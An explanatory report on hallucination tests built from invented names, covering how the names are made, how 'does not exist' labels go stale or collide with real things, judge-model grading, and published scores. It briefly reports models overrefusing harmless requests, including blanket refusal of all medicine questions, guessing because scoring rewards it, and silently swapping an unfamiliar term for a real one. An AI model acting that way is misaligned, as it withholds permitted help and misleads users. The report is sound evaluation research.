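# Keeping AI tests built on invented names valid over time

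## Why AI models are tested on things that do not exist

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and it sometimes produces detailed descriptions of things that are not real. To measure this tendency, a researcher can make up a name, say for a bookshop or a species of plant, ask the model to describe it, and count any specific description as an error. An *invented item* is a test question about a term or entity that its makers believe does not exist. They cannot be certain, because nobody can search everywhere, and their belief can become false later as people coin words and open shops. Test names also end up in the text from which models learn. Dictionary-makers face a similar problem when they decide from written evidence whether a word exists, and their rules of evidence can help test writers.

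### What a model learns, and why it guesses

Developers build a language model from a *corpus*, a large collection of text that a computer can search and count. In the first stage, pretraining, the model adjusts to the corpus until it assigns realistic probabilities to text. For example, it gives "Paris" a much higher probability than "Tuesday" after "the capital of France is". In the second stage, post-training, developers reward some kinds of response over others, which makes the text predictor behave more like an assistant. The *training cutoff* is the date after which text is absent from the model's training data. Unless the model can search the web while it answers, it has no access to anything written later.

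Neither stage gives the model a reliable list of what it knows. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 600 billion parameters, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

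A model can learn spelling from a corpus because spelling follows patterns. No pattern links a person's name to their birthday, so the model can learn the date only if the corpus contains it. The corpus does contain many examples of the form of the answer, a day and a month. A model fitted to this form spreads its probability over plausible dates, 364 of which are wrong for each person. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts like these. The error rate after pretraining is at least the share of training facts that occur exactly once, apart from some correction terms that are small when the corpus is large and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus occur only once, we should expect wrong answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions, even if the corpus contains no mistakes. Errors are not inevitable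 for every possible program, since one that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never err, but it would be a very poor model of language.

This argument is about facts that appear rarely in the training data, and an invented name does not appear there at all. The theorem does not directly cover invented names, because it concerns questions that have a right answer, but the same mechanism seems to apply. A request to describe a bookshop in Hong Kong has the same form whether or not the shop exists, and a description usually follows a request of that form.

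Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training, which could teach a model to say "I don't know", often teaches it to guess instead, because developers tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right is then worth *p* points on average, and "I don't know" is worth zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average value of a guess becomes *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

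Some experimental evidence supports the view that how often models guess depends on what they are rewarded for. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) describes training in which models earned credit for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Scoring is therefore a cause of guessing that developers can change, though it may not be the only one.

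"I don't know" is one form of *abstention*, which means any response that declines to describe the item, doubts that it exists or asks what is meant. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a test with 62,411 invented items, also counts a response as abstention if the model breaks an unfamiliar term into parts and offers an openly tentative guess at its meaning. One of the items is an event called the "Delta Air train crash". The model Gemma 3 12B placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and so failed. Qwen 3 8B replied that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name, which counts as abstention. The *hallucination rate* on such a test is the share of questions about invented items on which the model does not abstain. Some papers call this the false acceptance rate.

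### A test without an answer key

To grade a model on an ordinary factual question, somebody has to know the answer. Asking about an invented item removes that need. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, ask models about a Hong Kong bookshop named Storyhouse. If no such shop exists, anything a model states about its stock or address is wrong, so the grader only has to check whether the model described the shop or abstained. Jung and Gonen call giving any information about a non-existent concept "hallucination by definition".

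Invented names also suit tests of models trained on different corpora, because a name that nobody has written down is missing from all of them. If a tester asks about an obscure real fact instead, they cannot tell whether a particular model had a chance to learn it, since outsiders seldom know what is in a developer's training data. Bang and colleagues chose non-existent things for this reason. The supply of names is also nearly endless, since a program can make new ones by recombining parts of real ones.

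Tests on real but obscure facts need more upkeep, because each question needs an answer that is correct, unambiguous and still current. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, deducts points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised "ambiguous or erroneous questions" in version 1.1, released in October 2026. Automating the writing of questions does not eliminate errors. In another part of their test, Bang and colleagues had a language model write questions and answers from Wikipedia pages, and 97.2% of the answers in a sample they checked were correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a program that compares a model's answer with a stored list of accepted wordings will mark a valid answer wrong if it is missing from the list.

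Tests on real facts give a good idea of how much models still guess. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models then available. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, a rate of 59% means it gave 177 wrong answers among the remaining 300, or about 18% of the whole test. The lowest rates on the same test were about 4%, for two Gemini 4 models. GPT-6.2 Astra got more facts right than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so knowing many facts does not by itself make a model abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

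No description of an invented item can be correct, so the formula (setting partial answers aside) reduces to the share of questions on which the model did not abstain. A model that refused every question would therefore score perfectly. To see whether models abstain selectively, Jung and Gonen also asked the same models about common, real concepts.

### Hallucination and factuality

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. Kalai and colleagues apply the word to plausible falsehoods, and so judge it against the state of the world. Bang and colleagues object to this usage. They reserve "factuality" for agreement with the world, as established by some outside source, and judge hallucination against the training data and conversation text available to the model.

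In their example, someone in late 2024 asks a model with a training cutoff of September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics. The model names the Tokyo games, held in 2021. The answer is false because the Paris games had taken place by then, but it is outdated rather than hallucinated, because the training data support it. A model that makes up a birthday will be right about one time in 365, and on this definition the correct answer is still a hallucination.

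The narrower definition suits invented items better, because newer text can fix outdated information, whereas making things up needs a different fix. In this report, *hallucination* therefore means specific information that a model gives without support in its training data or in the text before it. This definition is hard to apply directly because testers can seldom inspect the training data. With an invented item, they instead assume that the data contains no support, since presumably nobody has written about a thing that does not exist.

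The Storyhouse question relies on two assumptions: that Hong Kong has no such shop, and that the training data contain nothing about one. Usually both are true or both are false, since people mostly write about shops that exist. But suppose somebody opens a Storyhouse in Hong Kong after a model's cutoff. A model that describes its unusual collection of novels is still hallucinating, because it has no source for the claim, but the label "does not exist" is now false and the description might even be accurate. Or suppose the shop never opens, but the HalluLens paper, which prints the name and states that the shop does not exist, enters the training data of a later model. The label is still true, but the model can now abstain because the paper supplies the answer, so the item no longer measures how it handles an unfamiliar name.

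### How a "does not exist" label goes wrong

The label on an invented item serves as the answer key, but it is less stable than an ordinary one. Another question in HalluLens asks who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The answer is President Truman, and no later event can change that. But the claim that no shop has a certain name could become false any day, if someone opens a shop with that name.

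Researchers call a name "non-existent" when a search for it finds nothing. Such a search shows only that the name is *unattested*, meaning that it does not appear in the sources searched, up to a stated date. Jung and Gonen explicitly treat "unattested" as a stand-in for "non-existent". They discard any candidate with an exact match in Dolma, a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. However, Dolma ends in 2023, and an exact-match search will miss a thing that people have described in other words.

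A *collision* is an invented name that matches something that already existed. One sample term in PhantomBench, "levamisole dermatitis", was made by recombining pieces of real medical vocabulary. Levamisole is a worming drug that dealers sometimes mix into cocaine, and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. *Pathologic manifestations of levamisole-adulterated cocaine exposure* describes characteristic skin lesions in people who have taken the mixture. The lesions are often on the ear lobes and cheeks, and microscopy shows inflamed small blood vessels. Doctors may not call this condition "levamisole dermatitis", but if a model explained the term as a skin reaction to levamisole, the test would count its description of a real condition as a hallucination.

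A *stale item* is one whose label was true at first but became false because the term or thing has since come to exist. One example involves Soundslice, a company whose software reads sheet music from photographs. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) reports that screenshots of ChatGPT conversations began to appear in the scanner's error logs. They contained guitar tablature typed in plain characters, a format that ChatGPT had been telling people the scanner supported, although it did not. The company then built the feature, as Willison (2025) recounts in a note with the same title. Before then, a question about how Soundslice imports typed guitar tablature would have been a valid test item about an invented feature. Once the feature was live, a correct answer to the same question would have been marked wrong.

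*Contamination* is a model's exposure to a test item, or to text about it, through training or live search. Researchers at Gothenburg University invented an eye disease, bixonimania, and published fake papers about it online. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot then presented the disease as real. The word had no *referent*, meaning nothing it stood for, but there was now text about it. A chatbot that repeated the fake papers was giving false information that had a source, which is a failure of factuality and not a hallucination under Bang and colleagues' definitions. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* notes that the condition now has its own Wikipedia page. A model that has read about the hoax can therefore reject the disease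 without any general skill at recognising what it does not know. Simply counting how often the word occurs does not distinguish the fake papers, which *use* it as the name of a condition, from articles about the hoax, which *mention* it as a word.

These faults distort a hallucination rate in different directions. Collisions and stale items push it up, because true descriptions count as errors. Contamination can push it up or down, depending on whether the text that reached the model presents the name as real. So far, the effect of collisions and stale items looks small in the one large test that has measured it. Jung and Gonen had a model with web search check 2,260 of their items, and it flagged 104 of them, or 4.6%, as existing. When they removed those items, no hallucination rate moved by more than 1.12 percentage points. But they ran this check once, when the test was new, and names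 have more time to come into use the longer a test stays in circulation.

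## How invented names are made and what the tests find

Whether an invented name matches something real depends largely on how its makers built it and where they checked for existing uses. How they built it also affects how easily a model can spot the fake. Bang and colleagues used two methods for HalluLens, and Jung and Gonen used a third for PhantomBench. A group of microbiologists has since published a small set of names ranging from obvious fakes to convincing ones.

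### Swapping parts of real names

Most of the HalluLens set is made up of 8,000 names, 2,000 each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. A species name has two Latin words, a genus shared with close relatives and an epithet that picks out one species within the genus. Bang and colleagues took species names from the Integrated Taxonomic Information System, a public database with more than 145,000 records, and medicine names from a list of about 250,000 drugs. They swapped words between names of the same kind to make new ones, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", then checked that the new names were not in the source database.

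This check needs no web search, and anyone can repeat it because the database is a fixed list. But it only rules out collisions with names on that list, so an invented name will pass if it matches a species that biologists have described but the database lacks.

### Asking language models for names

Language models made up the other 1,950 names in HalluLens, which are for businesses, historical events and product brands. In the prompt for businesses, the user claims to be opening, say, a café in a particular city and asks for names that don't already exist there but "sound familiar". In the prompt for events, the user claims to be writing fiction about a particular country. Bang and colleagues varied the place and the type of business, event or product to keep the names diverse.

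A test that takes all its names from one model can favour that model, because models often recognise their own inventions. Mistral Nemo, for example, did best on names it had made up, although it still accepted about 75% of them as real. Bang and colleagues therefore rotated three models from different companies, with two proposing names and the third combining the proposals. When they replaced one of the three, GPT-4o, with Claude 3 Sonnet, the ranking of the models they compared stayed the same. Finally, they searched for each name with Brave Search, a web search engine, and kept only those it did not find.

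### Recombining the vocabulary of a field

Jung and Gonen's method produces technical terms from medicine, science and law, and "entities", the names of particular events, places and creative works. They started from 17 lists of real examples.

The program first makes new words by blending real ones. It cuts two words where a common prefix or suffix begins or ends, then joins the first piece of one to the last piece of the other, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The replacements can also be real words, so some terms contain no new word, such as "levamisole dermatitis", which happens to describe a real condition.

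To make an entity, the program counts short word sequences in real names. It treats common ones, such as "Battle for" or "Methods in", as patterns, and rarer ones, such as "Wagner" or "Intelligent Human", as the distinctive part of a name. It then joins a pattern to a distinctive part, producing a historical event called "Battle for Wagner" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

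The program produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen removed 28.3% of them after searching Dolma, which contains 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also removed some of the entities that shared a pattern, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities.

### A scale from fake to realistic

Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, describe a much smaller set of 200 invented names for bacteria. The group, led from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Braunschweig, wanted to know whether language models could help to fill gaps in databases of bacterial traits. They made fifty names with each of four recipes:

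| Recipe | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Amber Field |
| Two Latin-looking words | Solispira lumina |
| Real genus, invented epithet | Mycobacterium ferrum |
| Invented genus, real epithet | Temporibacter coli |

A companion web page, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, states that the names are absent from every recognised database. This check is more convincing for bacteria than for bookshops because a tester knows where to look. A bacterial name becomes official when it appears in one particular journal and enters the registries.

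Münch and colleagues asked each model to rate its knowledge of the species rather than describe it. The model could answer limited, moderate or extensive, or "NA" if it did not recognise the name, and they counted every answer except "NA" as a hallucination. Across 57 models, about a third of the answers claimed some knowledge. GPT-5 nano did best, rejecting 199 of the 200 names, while Llama 3.2 3B rejected only 8%.

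Ratings are easy to grade, but a model that claims limited knowledge of "Solispira lumina" has overstated what it knows without inventing any facts about it. The main version of the question also defines "limited" to include species with fewer than ten scientific articles, which is literally true of a species with none, although the question does tell the model to answer "NA" for names it doesn't recognise. Whether claims of limited knowledge are counted makes a large difference for the weakest models. According to Münch and colleagues, these models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge on about 65% of questions, and including limited knowledge raises the figure to about 92%. The strongest models stayed at or below 0.5% on both measures.

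### How a judge model decides that a response abstains

When models answer in free text, somebody has to read each response and decide whether it abstains. With tens of thousands of responses, test makers give this job to another language model, known as a judge. Jung and Gonen used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge sees the term, the question and the response, and has to return "True" if the model "appropriately abstains with sufficient uncertainty", or "False" if it gives information about the term as though it existed. The hallucination rate is

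HR = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[response *i* does not abstain],

where *N* is the number of questions and the bracket equals 1 for a response that does not abstain and 0 for one that does. On a sample of 1,060 invented terms, a rate of 41.6% corresponds to 441 responses without abstention.

To validate the judge, Jung and Gonen had four people label 120 responses, 64 of which were abstentions. They then used a published procedure that leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the judge and that person each agree with the other three. The judge passed all four comparisons. The procedure gives the judge a small allowance because it costs less than a person, so passing means it was roughly as good as a human rater.

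Bang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and asked it a slightly different question, whether the response shows that the model believes the thing exists. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 94.77% of 440 responses. An error rate of about one in twenty hardly matters when comparing a model that scores 19% with one that scores 66%, but it makes scores of two or three percent hard to interpret.

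Their criterion is also strict about hedged answers. One Claude model described "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that this was all it could confidently provide. Despite the hedge, the reply treats the plant as real. A judge that looks for "sufficient uncertainty" might be more lenient, so it's unwise to compare the HalluLens and PhantomBench percentages directly.

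A response correctly judged as "abstains" can still contain false information. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained false or invented information. For example, Qwen 3 8B's reply about the "Delta Air train crash" counts as an abstention, but it went on to describe a Delta plane grounded in 2017 by a train derailment near Atlanta's airport. The hallucination rate leaves out these errors, so it understates how much false information models give when asked about an invented item.

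### Questions that presume the thing exists

Jung and Gonen asked about each name in several ways. "What does 'X' mean?" and "When was 'X' first identified?" presuppose that X is real, while "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" does not. The table gives hallucination rates, in percent, for eight of the models on the sample of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it appear? | Where? |
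|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.5 | 54.6 | 32.1 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

Every model in the table did worse when asked what a term means than when asked whether it exists. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model that Jung and Gonen tested, accepted about one term in sixteen when asked about existence but explained the meaning of two in five, so it must have explained many terms whose existence it would not have confirmed. Asking whether a term exists also hints that it may be fake. People who come across an unfamiliar term are more likely to ask what it means, so the results for that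 question are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

Presumption cannot be the whole explanation. Questions about dates and places also presume that a term exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B gave a date for fewer than 1% of the terms but confirmed that 14% existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning has many plausible answers, whereas a date has to be specific. Consistent with this, questions about a term's origin, its uses or its relation to other ideas also produced more hallucinations than questions about dates and places. The scoring rules may also contribute, because a model that treats a term as real but replies that it has no particular date of origin is scored as abstaining.

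Münch and colleagues also varied whether the question allowed "NA" as an answer. Llama 3 8B, a small model, claimed knowledge of 98% of the invented bacteria when "NA" was not an option. Allowing "NA" in a short question barely lowered the figure, to 97.5%. It fell to 74% only when the question also explained each category in detail.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem especially likely to go along with a false presumption. DeepSeek-R1 32B confirmed the existence of 9% of the invented terms but explained the meaning of 67%. But when Jung and Gonen raised GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning setting from low to medium, the share of invented terms whose meaning it explained fell from 55% to 41%. This comparison is shaky because the rates cover only finished responses. At medium, the model often ran out of space before it reached an answer, and it finished only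 a quarter of its responses about where a term came from.

BullshitBench, a test of 100 questions with nonsensical premises, gave broadly similar results. According to Arena, a platform that compares AI models, extended reasoning made most models outside Anthropic's Claude family worse at noticing the nonsense. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from all vendors accepted such premises at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025, when Claude models began to object to more than 70% of them. Arena takes the gap between vendors as a sign that developers can train models to challenge bad premises, and that larger models are not automatically better at it.

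### Scores on older models

The HalluLens scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the newest of the 13 models in the original paper date from 2024. On the invented species and medicines, rates ranged from 11% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95% for Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o at 66%. On the invented businesses, events and products, the rates were 2% for Llama, 78% for Mistral and 19% for GPT-4o. The paper's results table shows that the first group of names was harder for all 13 models, although its commentary describes the second group as harder. The models ranked similarly on both groups, with 62 of the 78 possible pairs in the same order.

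Bacteria were the hardest category for most models. GPT-4o accepted 91% of the invented bacteria but only 22% of the invented medicines. One likely reason is that swapping words between species names leaves a real genus in the invented name. A model can use information about that genus to produce a plausible description of the invented species, but it has less relevant information to use for a made-up printer brand.

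Larger models often did better in HalluLens, but the Llama family shows that differences other than size can easily affect the comparison. Jung and Gonen found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters explained 51% of invented terms, against 26% for one with 8 billion. They cite this as evidence that larger models are not always more reliable. However, the smaller model is version 3.1 and the larger is version 3.3. Bang and colleagues tested both versions at 70 billion parameters, and the rate on invented species and medicines rose from 41% in version 3.1 to 67% in version 3.3. Much of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from changes in training between the versions.

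Specialised training also had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But a legal version of Mistral 7B hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model. Its fluency in legal language may have made the fake terms easier to explain.

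### Do models abstain selectively?

A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, so a low rate of accepting invented names means little unless the test also includes real ones. In HalluLens, the two Gemma 2 models scored 0% on invented medicines because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or not.

Llama 3.1 8B accepted the invented names in HalluLens 13% of the time on average, the second-lowest rate of the models tested. In another part of the test, Bang and colleagues asked questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and Llama declined to answer 83% of them. GPT-4o declined only 4%, but it accepted invented names about three times as often as Llama. Llama may have lacked the answers to some of the questions it declined, because it is a small model and the questions covered obscure pages as well as famous ones.

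Jung and Gonen's check is cleaner because it uses only well-known concepts, each appearing at least 500 times in Dolma. Many of the models abstained far more often on invented concepts than on these common ones, so they distinguished the two to some extent. But the three models with the highest abstention rates on invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on the common ones. Part of their good performance may therefore come from a general tendency to abstain.

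The wording of refusals can reveal that a model has learned a stock response. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) compares two small models on invented names from HalluLens. LLaDA2.0-mini is a diffusion model, which fills in many words of a response at once and then refines them, while Ling-mini-2.0 writes one word after another. LLaDA's hallucination rate was 39%, and Ling's was 80%. But 564 of LLaDA's 1,215 refusals contained the phrase "As of now, there is no...", and another 297 shared a second formula. Ling's refusals were much more varied. The hallucination rate can't show whether LLaDA is better at recognising unfamiliar names or just picked up a stock refusal in training.

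Training can also make a model more cautious in general. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the October technical report on a family of open models, the last stages of training made the models refuse many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Such training might also lower a model's hallucination rate on invented names without making it better at recognising them. The 23 models that Jung and Gonen tested do not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

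### Invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones

To find out whether tests with invented names also predict how models handle real names, Jung and Gonen compared abstention on invented concepts with abstention on rare real ones, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma. Across eight models, four types of question and two groups of concepts, the 64 pairs of rates had a correlation of 0.78. With common concepts instead of rare ones, it was 0.31. The 64 pairs are far from independent because they come from only eight models, but the difference between the two correlations is large.

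Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five kinds, including admitting ignorance, suggesting a typo and asking for more context. For a typical model, about 9% of the abstentions on invented concepts would have to change category to match the mix for rare concepts, compared with about 43% to match the mix for common ones.

Models behave similarly with invented and rare names, which makes invented names a useful substitute in fields such as medicine, where rare terms matter and reliable questions about them are expensive to write. However, a good response to an invented name may be a bad response to a rare one. A model is right to deny that an invented disease exists, but denying that a rare disease exists could mislead a patient.

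### Why convincing names collide more often

A model can reject "Amber Field" as a bacterium without knowing much about bacteria, because it does not look like a scientific name. To reject "Mycobacterium ferrum", the model needs some sense of which mycobacteria it has read about, and this is the ability testers want to measure. Convincing invented names also more closely resemble the mistakes people make, such as misremembering a drug's name.

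Jung and Gonen found some direct evidence that models hallucinate more about invented concepts with convincing names. They scored each name on how natural it looks, using measures such as the probability that a language model assigns to it and its similarity to the real term it came from, then compared the scores with how often seven models hallucinated about the concept. More natural names went with more hallucinations in all seven models, but the correlations were only about 0.2, so most of the variation between names has other causes.

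A name looks natural when it follows the patterns people use to make real names, and because people keep using those patterns, an invented name can become a real one. Biologists have given the epithet *lusitanica* ("Portuguese") to many species, so a program that attaches it to another genus may produce the name a biologist might choose for a new member of that genus found in Portugal. Someone opening a café could type the prompt that Bang and colleagues used and receive the same suggestions. Mechanical recipes also often produce phrases that people have already written, as with the 28.3% of Jung and Gonen's candidates that turned up in Dolma.

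Stranger names would be less likely to match real ones later, but they would also be easier for a model to reject. PhantomBench contains both plausible and strange names. A "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" could easily open next year, while "vibrator third palatalization" is unlikely ever to mean anything. Jung and Gonen had two fluent English speakers rate a sample of invented and rare real names for plausibility on a scale from 1 to 5. Invented terms averaged 3.9 and rare real terms 3.5, while invented entities averaged 3.7 and rare real entities 4.3. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the sample included only 10 real terms and 12 real entities, and the raters' agreement on terms was barely better than chance. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that the invented names are as convincing as real ones.

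The raters found the invented entities less specific than real ones, with an average of 2.6 against 3.6. Vague names cause a different problem for grading, because a model that explains one may not have invented anything. Jung and Gonen's example of a generic phrase is "purple vegetable", which anyone can explain from its parts even if nobody has ever used it as a name.

Searching a corpus catches many invented names that already belong to real things. The ones it misses are probably more common among natural-looking names, which are also the names that models most often describe. When testers compare natural-looking names with clumsy ones, some of the extra "hallucinations" on the natural-looking names may therefore be correct descriptions of real things.

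## What it means for a word, a person or a paper not to exist

When testers write "does not exist" beside an invented item, they could mean that nobody has ever written that string of letters, that the expression has no meaning, or that the name refers to nothing. A search for exact matches directly tests only the first. But a model that explains an invented term is wrong because the term has no meaning, and a model that describes an invented shop is wrong because there is no such shop. The search gives only indirect evidence of either.

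### Strings, meanings and referents

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. People often write sentences that nobody has written before, and readers understand them because they know the words and the grammar. Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" to try out on Google, and its meaning is clear. The string "asdfghjkl" appears on many web pages because people run a finger along the middle row of the keyboard, but it doesn't mean anything. "Perpetual motion machine" is a common phrase with a clear meaning and no referent. Once parents agree on a name for their new baby, the name has a referent even if nobody has written it down.

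What must not exist depends on the question. "What does 'X' mean?" has no right answer if X has no meaning, while "Where did 'X' take place?" has none if there was no such event. Jung and Gonen check both kinds of item with the same exact-match search, which can make an old idea look new if its spelling changes slightly. One of their examples, "constantflow element", differs from an ordinary phrase only by a missing space.

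To see how common this was, Jung and Gonen had a model reword 2,260 invented items without changing their meaning. For 156 of them, or 6.9%, at least one rewording appeared in Dolma. The true share is probably lower, because 13 of the 42 cases they inspected named a different concept. Removing all 156 items changed no hallucination rate by more than 1.70 percentage points.

### What brings each kind of thing into existence

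A tester can sometimes settle whether a thing exists by checking a register, but only if things of that kind must be registered to exist.

| Kind of item | What brings it into existence | Where to check | Can a tester rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or saying | People use it to convey a meaning | Dictionaries and corpora | No |
| Person | Birth | National civil registers, mostly closed | Almost never |
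| Paper | Publication | Journal contents pages, indexes | Yes, given a full citation |
| Bacterial name | Publication in the official journal | Lists of accepted names | Yes, up to the date of the list |
| Animal species name | Publication under the zoological code | ZooBank and other databases | Not completely |
| Software package | Registration on a package index | The index itself | Yes, for that index on that day |
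| Shop | Opening for business | Company registers, maps | Rarely |

For species, publication creates only the name, since the organism was there already. The rules for publishing names differ between groups. Bacterial names have to go through one journal, but a zoologist can publish a new name in any work that meets the requirements of the International Code of Zoological Nomenclature. The code makes registration in ZooBank, its official register, compulsory for electronic publications but not for printed ones. A name missing from ZooBank might therefore be in a printed journal that few people read.

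It is easier to check that a software package doesn't exist than to check the same for a word, a person or a paper. The Python Package Index, from which programmers download add-ons for the Python language, allows only one project per name, so anyone can check whether a name is free. However, a package with the same name may exist on the equivalent index for JavaScript, and someone can register a free name within minutes.

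How sure a tester can be that a paper doesn't exist depends on how much detail the item gives. No index covers every preprint, thesis and conference paper, so a tester can't be sure that nobody has used a given title. But if the item also gives a journal, volume and page numbers, the tester can check those pages. A label saying the paper doesn't exist is then unlikely to become wrong, because journals rarely add papers to old volumes.

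Personal names are the hardest case. Suppose that in a country of 60 million people, one person in 1,000 has a certain first name and one in 10,000 has a certain surname. If the two are independent, the expected number of people with both is 60,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 6, and the chance that nobody has both is about e⁻⁶, or one in 400. With a surname that only one person in a million has, the expected number falls to 0.06 and the chance that nobody has the full name rises to 94%. Even then, the tester can't confirm that nobody has it, because many births go unregistered, people change their names, and few countries let the public search their records of living people. First names and surnames also tend to go together within communities, so a natural-sounding combination is likely to have more bearers than it would if the two were independent.

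Jung and Gonen left out names that seemed to refer to people. They did this for privacy, but it also meant they didn't have to show that nobody had those names. A tester who wants to ask about invented people can add a checkable detail. For example, nobody can prove that a made-up chemist has no namesake, but it is easy to check that no one with that name won the 1987 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### When an invented name matches something real

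Suppose a tester invents a bookshop and a model describes a real one with the same name. The tester might want to keep the item, reasoning that the real shop is not the one they invented. An argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) seems to support this.

Kripke begins with a story about a substance that looks like gold. The description alone isn't enough to tell whether the story is about gold or fool's gold. We would have to trace the historical connection between the story and a particular substance. Similarly, digging up animals with every feature of the mythical unicorn would not by itself prove that unicorns had existed, because somebody might have made up the myth and matched the animals by chance. Kripke says the same about fictional people. Finding a real detective with Sherlock Holmes's exploits would not show that Conan Doyle had been writing about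 him.

Kripke also makes the stronger claim that no merely possible person would have been Holmes either. Many different people could have performed Holmes's exploits, and nothing in the stories picks out one of them. In *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, he argues against a view he attributes to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that asking whether Holmes exists amounts to asking whether the things commonly said about him are true. On that view, a detective who fits the stories well enough is Holmes, so an invented name can gain a referent when a match later appears.

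If Kripke is right, a Storyhouse that opens in Hong Kong next year will not be the shop in HalluLens, provided its owner has never heard of the test. The shop that Bang and colleagues made up will still not exist. But this doesn't justify marking a model wrong for describing the real shop. The model receives only the words of the question, and a customer asking about the real Storyhouse would type the same words, so the most sensible interpretation available to the model is that the question is about the real shop.

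Fiction is a poor comparison for test items in other ways. Kripke calls a chance match with Holmes "fantastically unlikely", which is reasonable for a character with so many recorded exploits. A test item may give only a name, a type of business and a city, so chance matches are much more likely. Schwarz objects in *Kripke on empty names* that Kripke's examples are biased towards fictional characters in simple sentences such as "Sherlock Holmes is a detective", which Kripke treats as pretended assertions. A test question differs because the model has no evidence that the tester is pretending.

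The argument is also about proper names and words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger". It does not cover purely descriptive phrases. The phrase "purple vegetable" applies to an aubergine whether or not the person who coined it had ever seen one.

Kripke's idea of a historical connection is still useful for grading when a model's description of an invented shop fits a real one, because the grader can ask whether text about the real shop could have reached the model. If the shop opened after the training cutoff and the model had no web search, the match is a coincidence and the description is still a hallucination. If the shop is older and the model gets several specific details right, the model probably learned them from text about it, and the tester should drop the item.

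Sometimes a model swaps the invented name for a similar real one without saying so. Jung and Gonen give the example of "deathinducing excitation", which a model may replace with "death-inducing signaling complex", a real group of proteins involved in cell death. The model's explanation may be accurate for the real term, but the user asked about a different one and is unlikely to notice the swap.

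### New sayings that make sense

In April 2025, people discovered that they could type a made-up phrase into Google, add the word "meaning", and get an explanation of it as if it were a saying. The explanations appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above Google's search results. The most famous phrase was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained* (Orland, 2025), the overview's explanation was that the phrase is a warning that you can't trick the same person twice, and that the badger probably came from badger baiting, a historical blood sport.

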